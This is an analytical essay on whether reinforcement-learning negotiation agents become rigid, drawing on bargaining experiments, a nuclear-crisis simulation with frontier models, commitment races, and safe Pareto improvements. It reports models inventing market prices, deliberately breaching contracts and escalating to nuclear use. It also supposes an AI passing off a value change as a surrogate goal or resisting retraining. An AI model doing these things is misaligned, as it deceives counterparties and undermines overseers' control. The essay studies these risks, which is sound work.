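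Imitation taught the models to hold out for more. In most tests it roughly doubled their share of the gain, but when the larger model played the seller against GPT-4.1, it closed 49 per cent of possible deals, down from 97 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the seller's closing rate to 99 per cent and lowered its share of the gain to 40 per cent, almost exactly where it had begun.

Bergemann and colleagues trace this reversal to the reward, which gave the agent zero both for walking away and for a deal that lost money. Any other deal earned a positive reward, so the agent had little reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, could lose a full point on a bad purchase. Bergemann and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, but neither group repeated its experiment with the other's reward, and the two experiments also used different opponents and models that behaved differently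 before training.

Another term in the reward bears more directly on rigidity. It deducted a quarter of a point when an agent accepted a deal worse than one it had already rejected. Suppose a buyer refuses $40, discovers that the seller will not go that low again, and considers $45. The buyer scores higher by walking away unless the deal at $45 would give it more than a quarter of the available gain. Bergemann and colleagues added the term to encourage consistent behaviour. It cannot have had a large effect on the bigger model, which closed at least 93 per cent of possible deals after reinforcement learning. The smaller model closed only about 68 to 78 per cent, but the experiment does not show whether the term contributed to this. In a crisis, a rule like this would penalize a negotiator for the kind of concession that might prevent a war.

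### Options the model never tries

SocialRL trained separate versions of its small model for six games: two about price, two about dividing goods, one about a job negotiation, and one about scheduling a meeting. It scored only the final outcome, with zero for running out of time.

Reinforcement learning alone failed on the Craigslist game. The untrained model opened below its target only 3 per cent of the time, so the algorithm had almost no successful low offers to reinforce. The researchers first had to train the model to imitate examples of better haggling, which raised the figure to 71 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 78 per cent, made the first offer lower still and slowed the later concessions.

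A training algorithm cannot reinforce a concession, a pause or a compromise that the model never attempts, so whoever chooses the training examples strongly influences which options the finished agent will have. Governments faced a similar limit in 1914, when a chancellor could not order an eastern deployment because his staff had no current timetable for one.

The trained models also sounded more committed. In the job negotiation, the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 2 to 43 per cent, though the sentences were usually polite. On Craigslist, the model sometimes invented market prices to justify its offers, which Hua and colleagues count as a flaw.

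Tougher language came with more agreements in one game and fewer in another. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, failed negotiations fell from 4.5 per cent after imitation training to 0.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. In a scheduling game, a model trained only to haggle over prices arranged a meeting 92 per cent of the time but got the best possible slot in only 16 per cent of games. After training on scheduling, it arranged a meeting 74 per cent of the time and got the best slot in 38 per cent of games.

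Policies worked better in a new game when it resembled the one they were trained on. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. In both games, the players negotiate a single price. Training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score to 0.17 and the job negotiation score from 0.48 to 0.31. The scheduling agent had evidently carried over habits that hurt its performance in the other games.

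The order of training mattered too. When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six games in turn, its average score was 0.63 with the order they had designed and 0.56 with a deliberately bad one. The Craigslist score fell from 0.61 to 0.49 while the model trained on dividing goods, but later training brought it back up to 0.57. At this scale, a bargaining policy seems fairly easy to change as long as training continues.

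### The pull of the first price

A low opening offer works partly because the model on the other side is easily influenced. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) simulated negotiations over ten terms of a car deal, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The agents were copies of a large Qwen3 model with instructions but no special training in negotiation. Each had private preferences, and the researchers could tell one side, both sides or neither what the other wanted most.

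In 123 negotiations over the same type of car, the final price closely followed the first price either agent mentioned. The opening prices were not randomly assigned, so this is a correlation, and something else could have shaped both prices. The most obvious candidate was how much the buyer and seller cared about price, but that made little difference.

Knowing the other side's preferences did not help much either. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's result improved by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.04. The sellers understood what the buyers wanted, then gave it to them without asking for much in return. Requiring both sides to state one thing to give and one to ask for in exchange before every offer did not fix this, and among informed agents it raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13 to 20 per cent.

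If the other side's model tends to settle near the first number offered, reinforcement learning will reward extreme opening offers. That may explain much of the early success of Liu and colleagues' buyer. The reward for such offers could shrink quickly once developers train their agents to ignore them.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, tested how models bargain when failure is supposed to be catastrophic. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models had only their developers' general training, so the experiment shows the bargaining policies they already had.

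On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intended action, which could differ from the one they took. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was "Return to Start Line", chosen 45 times, or about 7 per cent of all choices. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) highlighted this finding, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models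 to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. According to Payne's appendix, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. Suppose the opponent is about to launch a major conventional attack, which Payne scored at 80. A player who returns to the start line, at 0, faces a gap of 80, while one who makes a minimal concession, at −5, faces a gap of 85 and loses slightly more territory. The conceding side got nothing in return, and a compromise could not end the crisis. Both sides lost forces as the fighting intensified, which was a reason for restraint but hardly a reason to choose a concession over returning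 to the start line.

*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with an AI model's help, made the same objection: "The models weren't being hawkish—they were following the rules." Payne's scoring favoured escalation, much as the German staff's weighted war games had favoured the western plan. The unused concessions are therefore poor evidence that the models could not concede.

But the rules cannot explain why the models played so differently from one another. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models because it kept choosing restraint, even when it wrote in its private reasoning that it was losing ground. In one game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne suspects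 that assistant training gave it a strong preference for restraint that enough pressure could overcome, but he could not check this from outside the company. The two sets of games also had different stories, so the deadline may not have caused all of the change.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed much less. With or without a deadline, its highest level in a typical game was about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack. It won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines. In one game, it held a large lead with a turn to go, took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated. With so few games, luck could account for some of this record. Newer versions of all three models have since come out and may behave differently.

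### Firmness and rigidity

A firm negotiator asks for a lot and concedes slowly, but changes course when the situation changes. A rigid one continues as before, because it has no alternative, because it would lose too much by switching, or because one step has already set off the next. To tell them apart, a tester can change something that matters, such as the opponent, the deadline or the consequences of failure, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

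By this test, most of the toughness in these experiments is firmness. At the end of training, Liu and colleagues' buyer raised its offer from $10 to $30 in two steps. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything, it still captured 13 per cent of the gain, while GPT-5.4 captured less than 2 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues compared five leading models and found that OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own cost, well above the others, but it also conceded faster than any of them and closed 96 per cent of possible sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, and it got the smallest share of the gain and the fewest deals. An agent can hold out and still reach agreement, as long as it eventually moves.

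GPT-5.2 was flexible rather than rigid in Payne's games. It adapted so sharply to a deadline that it surprised opponents who had learned to expect restraint. This flexibility is dangerous for a different reason than rigidity is, because developers who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

The clearest case of rigidity is the deadlock between iterations 12 and 20 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The buyer had learned to demand a very low price but had not yet learned when to relent, so it kept arguing while the seller kept refusing. This is the first form of rigidity, in which nobody has prepared an alternative. It lasted only a few iterations because training continued, but if a developer had stopped at iteration 16, the agent would have been unable to change that policy on its own. Bergemann and colleagues' seller, which failed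 to close half of the possible sales after imitation, may be another case, though they describe it as selective. A seller can reasonably lose some sales to get better prices on the rest.

The scheduling agent in SocialRL also shows some rigidity, because it kept using its habits in games where they made its results worse. Claude Sonnet 4's record under deadlines may be another example, though it covers only six games.

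None of these experiments tested the other two forms of rigidity. Agents could withdraw a "final offer" without penalty, since they usually negotiated with each opponent only once and had no reputation to protect. Except for the accidents in Payne's games, no move set off another automatically. The German plan was rigid in all three ways, and its most dangerous feature, the immediate attack on Liège, was of the third kind. These experiments don't show whether training could produce anything comparable.

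### When both sides have learned to bargain

Liu and colleagues trained their agents against an opponent whose weights never changed, as did Bergemann and colleagues. With a fixed opponent, changes in the agent's score reflect its own progress and not changes in the opponent. Bergemann and colleagues also worried that two agents learning together could settle into a useless pattern that works only between them. The drawback of a fixed opponent is that the agent learns how far that opponent will give way, but nothing about one that has learned to resist.

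Real negotiations could soon pair agents that different companies have trained separately. The nearest existing test is Bergemann and colleagues' comparison, in which five models from three companies negotiated 15,000 times with one another and with themselves. As far as is known, none of the companies had trained its model specifically to bargain against the others. The results were reassuring, since most pairings closed the great majority of possible deals. As a seller, o3 took 88 per cent of the gain when bargaining with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68 per cent when bargaining with another copy of itself. Payne's games also set models from different companies against each other, but the rules gave them nothing to agree on.

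Neither test includes two agents that separate developers have each trained by reinforcement learning to win negotiations. Liu and colleagues' buyer took 84 per cent of the gain from a soft seller. A seller trained the same way might learn to take as much from a soft buyer. The two could not both take that much from each other, so one would have to accept much less than it had learned to expect. If each had learned that the other side always gives way in the end, they could fall into a commitment race. They might also adjust to each other, as two copies of o3 did.

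Bergemann and colleagues suggest training an agent against a variety of models, including earlier versions of itself, so that it learns to deal with different kinds of opponents. That would help most if some of those opponents refused to give way, and if the score for deadlock reflected the harm it would do in practice. Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a quarter of its possible deals even against GPT-5.4, which had no special training as a seller.

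## Developer incentives and the early fixing of bargaining policies

Training can make an AI negotiator stubborn, but more training usually makes it more flexible. A bad bargaining policy would last only if somebody made it permanent, for instance by building it into a successor system that nobody could alter. Developers, or the AI systems they build, might have reasons to do this early, before anyone knows how well the policy works against other agents.

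### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why an agent might rush to bind itself. The argument concerns agents that choose every action by its expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and threatens others who will give in, so Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

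If both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Each would like to wait and learn more, but the one who waits may have to give way. Kokotajlo therefore expects agents in this position to commit much sooner than is good for them, while they still know little about one another.

Good intentions do not remove the danger. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two very capable AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing capacity, and the first can use all 100 while the second can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains and gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, or about 67 units for the first and 33 for the second. Both rules are defensible,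 but if the first AI has committed to fight anyone who violates the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the second has made the same commitment to the Nash solution, each will regard the other's reasonable request as bullying.

Kokotajlo argued that the stakes justified much more thought, but did not claim that this outcome was likely. People make threats too, but they find it hard to bind themselves for life, which an AI might do by altering its own code.

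In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in their demands before learning that they add up to 120 per cent.

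The incentive to commit early depends on what each AI expects of the other. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource worth 100. If neither has committed, they split it evenly. If only one has committed, the other accepts 40. If both have committed, they clash and get nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other AI has already committed unseen. Committing yields 60(1 − *p*) on average, while waiting yields 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 20 per cent. If each side also lost a further 100 in a clash, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. A more destructive clash therefore discourages early commitment only among AIs that suspect each other of it, and the incentive to commit is strongest for an AI that trusts its rival to wait.

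An AI could avoid deadlock by committing to demand 60 per cent unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible demand. But this would encourage others to make high demands, so the AI may prefer to commit unconditionally.

### How developers could rule out a safe Pareto improvement

DiGiovanni proposes safe Pareto improvements as an answer. These are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two AIs could agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining broke down, they would simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. They would avoid the destruction of a real war without either having to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness.

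Another example is a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a story about a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

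Developers could rule out surrogate goals without meaning to. DiGiovanni imagines a company that, for safety, strictly forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. A surrogate goal is a new value, so the rule covers it. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly consult a human, and thinks the exception would add very little risk.

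The scenario is remote, and by then the remedy would come too late for the people. The exception also weakens the rule, which is valuable partly because it leaves the AI nothing to interpret. An AI that had gone wrong could describe a change it wanted as a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this problem by supplying the surrogate goal themselves, with human approval, before deployment. Even so, the example shows how a sensible precaution can remove an option nobody was considering, much as the German staff removed one in 1913 when it stopped work on its eastern timetable.

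A company could also lose the option of using a surrogate goal just by fixing its AI's demands too early, since such a goal may work only if an agent adopts it before settling its demands. If an AI commits to a high demand and then acquires a surrogate goal, its opponents may suspect that it asked for so much because it expected to be safe from their threats. They would then have little reason to cooperate by redirecting those threats.

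DiGiovanni concedes that capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. The case for acting now is that they might not, and that keeping the option open often takes little effort.

### Developers and general staffs compared

Each organizational cause of the 1914 plans has a possible counterpart among AI developers, but the evidence for the parallels is uneven.

| Cause before 1914 | Possible counterpart | Support |
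|---|---|---|
| Officers' wish for certainty | Training on scores that are easy to measure | Experiments |
| Belief in attack | Customers who want a tough delegate | Mostly conjecture |
| Staffs shielded from correction | Secret training, and tests that developers design for themselves | Some evidence on safety, none on bargaining |
| Routines and missing options | Default settings that limit an agent | Untested hypothesis |
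| Tight coupling | One model behind many agents | Conjecture |

Officers liked the certainty of a single rehearsed plan, and engineers have a similar reason to prefer a score that a program can compute. They can record thousands of sale prices in an afternoon, but they cannot easily measure a quarrel a year later that a more patient agent would have avoided. In the experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning on bargaining results produced stronger but less honest negotiators. When the buyer and seller were trained together, they bargained aggressively rather than compromising, on terms that favoured the seller, and gained less between them than the untrained agents had. This is good evidence that a narrow score can produce a harmful policy, though it does not show that a company would keep using one.

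Customers could push developers in the same direction. A company that hires an AI to buy its supplies will judge it largely by the prices it pays, and the small model that Hua and colleagues tested lost money by revealing its limits. Some customers might go further and ask for an agent that visibly cannot concede, so that the other side has to, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The concern about prices is well founded, but it is a guess that customers would want an agent that cannot concede.

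German chancellors could not correct details they had not seen, and outsiders now know little about how companies train their leading models. Oesterheld and colleagues' most direct training method required models' output probabilities, which they could not obtain for most of the leading models. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies also write the standards by which others judge them. The group, which monitors companies' safety policies, says companies tend not to keep their commitments when a model is due for release. It cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the group, that classification should have required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, under OpenAI's own framework. It lists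 the release as a case of evading the rules. The Midas Project campaigns on this subject, and its example does not involve negotiation. Nobody has documented a company testing its negotiator only against opponents it expected to beat, which would parallel the German staff's weighted war games.

An agent can also become inflexible without anyone deciding that it should. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, suggests that ordinary engineering settings may act as commitments. If a buyer's software always ends the talks after five rounds, a seller who knows this cannot hold out for a sixth. A check that blocks unprofitable sales works like a promise never to sell below cost. Organizations already use such settings, often to control spending or prevent errors. The study presents their effect on bargaining as an untested hypothesis, but these settings are the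 closest counterpart to the rehearsed routines of 1914, which officers had also adopted for practical reasons.

If thousands of companies used copies of the same negotiating model, any such flaw would appear in all of their dealings at once, much as the German army's single plan sent it west whatever the dispute was about. Copies of an agent that always demanded 60 per cent would deadlock whenever they met. But copies can also understand each other well, and the two copies of o3 that Bergemann and colleagues paired reached deals. Tight coupling would need something more, such as software that automatically retaliates when talks fail, and that remains conjecture.

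Competition gives developers a reason not to examine any of this. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. When the market is large enough, the companies in the model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A company might do this because stopping would not protect it from the dangers its rivals create. The result is theoretical, not based on observing companies, and the model does not cover bargaining policies. But a company in that position would be unlikely to delay a release to study how its agents behave when negotiations fail.

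### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that developers can retrain a model quickly, whereas Moltke could not rewrite his timetables overnight. The deadlock in Liu and colleagues' experiment disappeared after a few more rounds of training, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. It has less control over a model whose weights other people have already downloaded. DiGiovanni's 60 per cent example rules out this safeguard by assuming that the successors cannot change their demands.

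AI agents do not yet keep their commitments reliably enough for that example to apply. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language models as customers and suppliers that wrote and then carried out contracts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned higher profits as suppliers than a cooperative reference agent, but they broke their contracts in up to 42 per cent of games. Making the terms easier to meet did not help much. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and about 56 per cent of the suppliers' were classed as deliberate. Agents that break contracts this readily are hard to trust, but they are also unlikely to carry out a ruinous threat merely because they promised to.

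This protection may not last. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes new ways for language-model agents to make contracts, so that they can cooperate when they cannot trust each other's promises, and a benchmark for testing these methods. Better enforcement would make beneficial deals more reliable, but it would also make it harder for an agent to withdraw a foolish demand.

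Commercial pressure also favours agreeable products, because most customers want an assistant that is pleasant and finishes the job. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but struggled to reach good deals. Claude's deals were close to the best possible total 21.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4's were 14.5 per cent of the time. Only about 8 per cent of either model's deals were both close to that total and fair. On this evidence, current agents usually fail by settling for poor or lopsided deals, which is almost the reverse of what a commitment race would produce.

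Developers have also not converged on one hard style of bargaining. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig 2026), various models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The models' choices differed from one another and varied with the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Before 1914, by contrast, every continental army had come to favour attack. The variety among models makes a shared bias toward hard bargaining less likely, but it also means that a tough agent may meet one with a very different idea of a fair split.

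Unlike a Prussian officer, an engineer who trains an AI negotiator can move to another team or company, and gains little from defending last year's version. Executives can overrule engineers, and customers can switch to a competitor. A model that resisted retraining to protect its own way of bargaining would be a closer counterpart to the Prussian officers, but the bargaining experiments did not test for this.

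Developers can also test their work far more easily than generals could, since they can run ten thousand simulated negotiations overnight. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and proposed a Concession-Rigidity Index, calculated from the pattern of an agent's offers. The humans adapted smoothly to their opponents and circumstances, while the models tended to anchor on particular positions. A company concerned about rigidity could include a measure like this in its tests. Simulations are less informative about rare, high-stakes disputes, because the agent has nothing real to lose.

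### Would capable AIs avoid the race unaided?

One reply to Kokotajlo is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would see the risk of committing too early. Kokotajlo hoped so but was not convinced, because seeing the risk does not remove the advantage of moving first. A careful AI would weigh that advantage against the value of thinking longer, and might still commit too soon.

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have no reason to rush into commitments. It considers distant ASIs that learn about each other by running detailed simulations. Each can choose its own commitment before simulating the other, so a rival's earlier commitment cannot put pressure on it. Both would therefore choose without seeing the other's choice, and would aim for a division the other was likely to accept.

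The post also suggests a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. Each AI claims a share of a pie and commits to punish excess in proportion to its size. If each claims 51 per cent, it destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment increases the other until each AI has 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie.

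The same rule works much worse for larger claims. If both AIs claim *d* per cent, leaving each other 100 − *d*, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* per cent.

| Each AI claims | Each AI keeps | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

In DiGiovanni's example, the rule would destroy more than half of the resource. The post assumes that superintelligent AIs would guess each other's claims accurately. That is plausible when an even split is the obvious answer, but much less plausible when the parties differ in strength or needs, as in the dispute over computing capacity.

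On 13 April the post's author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, worrying that an AI might accidentally imagine its rival accurately just by thinking about it. By 16 April the author saw a "potentially fatal flaw". An AI could add an exception to its policy, promising to yield to any rival that had made itself completely immovable before learning of the exception. This seems to bring the AI no disadvantage, since a rival who did not know of the exception cannot have been responding to it. But if many AIs reason this way, immovable rivals win after all, and the race returns. The author still thought the rule might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

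A commenter on the post suggested a different defence, in which an AI refuses unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose a rival demands 60 per cent when an even split is fair. If the AI accepts with a probability just below five in six, the rival gets slightly less on average than the 50 per cent it would have got by asking for half. This works against a rival that responds to incentives, but one that has already committed itself to its demand will keep asking for 60, and about one encounter in six will end in conflict. Two AIs with different ideas of fairness would also refuse some of each other's offers, each believing that the other was being greedy.

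More intelligent AIs would probably avoid the crudest races to commit first, in which neither side has considered that the other might be racing too. They might still have different ideas of fairness, though, and still be bound by commitments that they or their developers had made earlier.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to commit later, or to commit to less. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* distinguishes a full commitment, which settles how an agent will bargain, from a partial one, which only restricts its later choices. An AI might promise never to accept less than half, or hand the decision to a successor with a surrogate goal, and leave everything else open until it knows more. It could also temporarily refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by committing early. DiGiovanni notes the risk that the rival may also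 be refusing to learn about the AI's commitments.

A stricter proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. If two AIs both demanded 60 per cent, they would discover the conflict before either demand became final, and the one that committed second could withdraw. This would give them a pause like the one Conrad had in the Austro-Hungarian timetable. The proposal would depend on everyone registering commitments in the same place, and an AI that wanted an advantage could bind itself somewhere else.

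Safe Pareto improvements are more developed, and researchers have begun to test them. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal using 101 written scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in to both equally often. A simple instruction worked poorly, but retraining worked well, and so did a method with three separate steps. The model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten message without seeing the original. This method had the smallest side effects. It changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent in situations that involved burning money but no threat, compared with about 9 per cent for retraining.

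The tested models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which companies have long since replaced, and each could only give in or refuse. Real disputes allow many more responses. Bob might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, but the equivalent response to burned money is unclear. Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, or she will go back to the original threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) partly addresses the problem of trust by studying promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise never to use a particular action. However, a broken promise may already have done its harm by the time anyone checks.

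The newest work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), widens the range of disputes in which such improvements exist. It lets players replace a game with a symbolic version, called a token game, and promise to act on its result. In its example, the second player in a game of Chicken can also concede outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0.

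| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice and should play as they would have before. Neither is worse off in any outcome. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second concedes in reality and the first gives back 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, so conflict still happens but less often.

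Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could argue over who gets the gains. Two AIs could therefore deadlock over which method of avoiding deadlock to use, a difficulty researchers call the selection problem.

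Safer conflict could also encourage higher demands, just as insurance can encourage carelessness. An AI that would have asked for 50 per cent might ask for 60 once it knew that failure would lead only to a simulated war. Its opponents would expect this and refuse to join the scheme. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure them. The weaker one requires an AI to make the same demand whether or not the other side joins. The stronger one requires it to make the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not join. An AI that always asks for 60 per cent because it expects most others to join meets the weaker condition but fails the stronger one. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary, and an outsider would find the stronger one very hard to check.

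These schemes would be easier to adopt if developers prepared for them together, before their systems had made any binding demands. DiGiovanni suggests that companies could put norms of impartial bargaining into the published documents describing how their models should behave. They could also agree to test for the same failures, or promise not to release agents that can bind themselves irrevocably until someone has studied the consequences. In the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, commitment devices and consolidation among companies improve welfare in some circumstances but not all.

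Little of this coordination exists yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do, where outside participants urged it to start by clarifying the concepts and testing models for clearly bad behaviour. The group has since published a short report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements, but it says that very limited capacity is holding the work back. Any agreement would also face the pressure to ship that the Midas Project describes. Even if every leading company kept its word, a customer who wanted a rigid negotiator could train one from a downloadable model.
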